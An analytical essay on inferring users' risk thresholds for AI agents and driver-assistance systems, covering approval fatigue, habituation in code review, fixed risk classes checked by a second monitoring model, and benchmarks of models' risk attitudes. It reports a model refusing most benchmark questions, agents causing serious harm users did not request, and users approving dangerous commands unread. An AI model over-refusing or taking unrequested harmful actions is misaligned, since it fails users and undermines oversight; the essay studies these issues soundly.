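Users' tolerance for risk can grow without any change in their temperament. Under the D/K rule, the threshold rises when waiting is more burdensome (higher D) or harm would be less severe (lower K). One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which raises D. Others gave agents more freedom inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that lowers K because mistakes there do little damage. If backups reduce the harm from an accident to a tenth, a developer should accept ten times the risk, and should become cautious again on a system without backups.

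Some evidence suggests that users' trust in agents is well founded. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction from a novice set off about 5 actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. The people who delegated more therefore also got better results. However, expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent.

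Someone who has turned off approvals can only intervene by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat whether or not users' trust was well founded. The rise could still be a sign of well-founded trust, if experienced users have stopped checking every step and instead watch for trouble. Interruptions are also weak evidence about risk. The most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and danger was not among the top five.

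The best evidence of inattention comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Trust in the agent is a poor reason to approve a clearly dangerous command. Still, the testers had none of their own work to lose, so some may have noticed the danger and not cared. The testers who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50 requests.

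Inattention weakens even the one-sided bound. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a user would knowingly accept a risky action. A user who would accept it always approves, and a user who wouldn't accept it approves whenever they miss the danger. If they miss it 10% of the time, an approval raises the probability from 50% to 91%. If they miss it 86% of the time, which is the testers' rate if none of them approved knowingly, the probability rises only to 54%. Repeated approvals add little, because someone who did not read the first request probably did not read the next one.

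Approving a request without reading it can be sensible. If one request in 10,000 would destroy 1,000 minutes of work, reading every request saves an average of 6 seconds per request. Someone who needs 10 seconds to read each one is better off approving without reading. Their approval then reflects the usual risk of the agent's requests, so nothing can be inferred from it about this particular request.

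Knowing about problems with agents does not seem to make people check more. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is hard to explain if approvals closely follow beliefs about danger.

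*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 30.1% of the time in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half, while writing fewer comments on the code. Because the study compared the same people over time, stricter reviewers leaving can't explain the rise. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers whose trust had grown would approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers would also have less to comment on if the agents' code had improved, and the study did not measure whether it had.

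The three explanations predict different behaviour in situations that ordinary records rarely contain.

| Explanation | A clearly dangerous request | A new, unproven agent | Harm per approved action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater tolerance | The user understands it and may approve | Approvals stay fairly high | Rises |
| Better-founded trust | The user refuses | Approvals fall until the agent proves reliable | Stays level or falls |
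| Inattention | The user approves without reading | Approvals stay high if requests look familiar | Rises |

To tell them apart, a company would need to follow the same users over time and record how long they look at each request, independent ratings of each action's risk, and the outcomes. It could use harmless test requests to measure attention. To separate a changed belief from a changed threshold, it could occasionally ask users how likely they think an accident is, as Manski proposed for economic choices. None of these studies combines such records.

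### Driving styles

Users of driver-assistance systems can state a preference more directly by choosing a driving style. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max to its driver-assistance software. According to the company's release notes, it drives faster and changes lanes more often than the next-boldest profile.

Such a choice still gives only bounds on what the driver wants. Suppose a car can stay 1.0, 1.5 or 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and drivers pick the setting nearest to what they want. Someone who picks 1.5 wants between 1.25 and 1.85 seconds. Someone who picks 1.0 wants less than 1.25, but we can't tell how much less. A profile also combines several behaviours, so a driver may choose a bold profile for its speed but dislike its lane changes.

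A driver's use of the pedals may be more informative than their choice from the menu. A driver who presses the accelerator while the car waits at a junction would have taken a gap that the system rejected. One who brakes as the car pulls out would have rejected a gap that the system accepted. These overrides can give upper and lower bounds on the driver's critical gap, provided the driver is paying attention.

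Robotaxi passengers can't accelerate or brake, so the company decides how boldly the car drives. In 2025, Waymo told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had made its cars drive more assertively.

### The case for copying the user

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two views of what an AI agent is. On the proxy view, the agent represents its user and should reproduce that person's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might. On the tool view, the agent is a product for getting good results, and its developer should set or tightly limit its attitude to risk.

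The proxy view is most convincing when only the user stands to lose. In one of Clatterbuck and colleagues' examples, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre one. Both know that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant and are certain to get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate takes the chance, while Kate chooses the certain table. An assistant that sent Kate to the new restaurant because the average outcome is better would overrule her on a matter that affects nobody else.

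Users also differ too much for one setting to suit them all. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes random error and each developer's particular pattern, such as trusting agents with tests but not with security. So a single rating is an unreliable measure of a developer's general willingness to delegate, with a reliability of only about 0.28. A proxy therefore has to learn what its user accepts in each kind of work.

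The main difficulty is deciding which behaviour to copy. A system that perfectly imitated the testers in Anthropic's experiment would approve 86% of dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that copies people's behaviour also copies the effects of any mistaken beliefs they have about risk.

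A better proxy would estimate the threshold the user applies when attentive and well informed. It would give more weight to decisions the user took time over and to limits they stated in advance. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. Such statements show upper limits that approvals don't. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that changes how often it consults a developer based on their responses, but keeps hard boundaries separate from the guidelines it adjusts.

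### The case for fixed and disclosed risk classes

A developer can avoid inferring thresholds by sorting actions into classes according to the harm they might do. If the developer publishes the classes, users know in advance what the agent will do without asking, and outsiders can test whether the agent follows them. After an accident, it is also clear who chose the rule.

In outline, Claude Code's auto mode has a second model check any action that could do real damage, instead of asking the user. More than twenty default rules set out what this model should block. Anthropic puts them in four groups: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Users can change the rules, the exceptions and the list of systems they trust, but Anthropic fixes the instructions for judging what an action would do.

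In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may be doing different work. Both results come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

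Classes work badly when the same type of action can be trivial or disastrous. Deleting a file matters little if it has a backup, but may matter a lot if it is the only copy. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing users whether an action can be undone, and a class could depend on that as well as on the type of command. This would match what developers want. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, over half of the responses were about making agents' actions limited, visible or reversible.

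Automatic checks also reduce the evidence about individual users. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode are interrupted at all. Users who make so few decisions reveal very little about their thresholds, so a company that starts with fixed classes may find it hard to personalise them later.

### When other people bear the risk

The gap a driver accepts also puts the people in the oncoming car at risk, and they never agreed to it. Suppose a driver who accepts a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 counts only their own losses. If the people in the other car would lose just as much in a crash, counting everyone's losses lowers the threshold to 1 in 20,000.

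A system can't correct for this by halving every threshold it infers, because some drivers already take other people into account, and the system can't tell how much from their choices. It is simpler to set a limit and apply the user's threshold or the limit, whichever is lower, which overrides only reckless users' thresholds. Somebody still has to decide how much danger is acceptable to avoid a given delay, but a legislature or regulator can do so openly and for everyone on the road.

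The limit should not be as low as possible, because a car that waits for a perfect gap holds up the drivers behind it, who may then take risks of their own. D should include their delay, just as K should include injuries to people in the oncoming car.

The same reasoning applies to software. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers. The patients or passengers who depend on such a system have no say in these approvals, so a developer's habit of clicking "allow" is a poor reason for an agent to take risks with the system.

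Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that companies that build agents owe duties to society as well as to users, and that an agent matched to a reckless user can leave nobody accountable for the harm it does. After Tesla introduced Mad Max, Reuters reported that the American road-safety regulator was seeking information from the company. The regulator also said that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, but a robotaxi has no driver to hold responsible.

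These arguments are compatible if each applies to a different kind of loss. An agent can follow its user's threshold for losses to the user, and use fixed classes where it has little evidence about that threshold or where a mistake would be irreversible. Where other people would be harmed, the user's threshold should apply only below a limit the user cannot raise.

### How cautious models are by default

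An agent that has no estimate of its user's threshold defaults to the underlying model's attitude to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* tested nine models in 21 settings, including medicine, investment and the model's own computing power. Each question offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. Most of the recent models were close to risk-neutral, and in nearly every scenario they chose mainly by comparing average payoffs.

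Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, showing strong risk aversion in six of the 13 realistic scenarios. In one, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or accept a coin flip between 80 and 10 such decisions. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, although the gamble averages 45. It explained that human oversight catches errors and that more autonomy was not worth gambling for.

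Some models were more cautious on a person's behalf than on their own. Offered a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Opus 5 switched to a sure payment at 9.1 tokens for itself and 8.0 for a human. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 and 7.8. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 in both cases, which the benchmark counts as risk-neutral. The models had no information about the person's own attitude to risk, so the extra caution reflects an assumption about people in general.

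Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four models the researchers tested for stability. When they repeated the same question, its switching point varied with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, while no other model's exceeded 0.034. These figures contradict the paper's text, which describes Opus 5 as the most stable. Its switching point also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time.

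Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers excluded it from their main analysis. They describe this as more extreme risk aversion, but the refusals may have depended more on wording. In the autonomy scenario, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

Even odds are also far from the probabilities that matter most for an agent's permissions. A model that makes risk-neutral choices about coin flips may choose quite differently when there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and the benchmark did not test this.

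*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six older models with 100 people on steering a drone, prioritising emergency patients and investing money. Participants first rated the danger and then chose how boldly to act, so a model that merely underestimated the danger did not count as bold. Five of the models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models differed from one another less than the people did, so users who had to choose among such models and could not adjust them would find a narrower range of attitudes to risk than exists among the users themselves.
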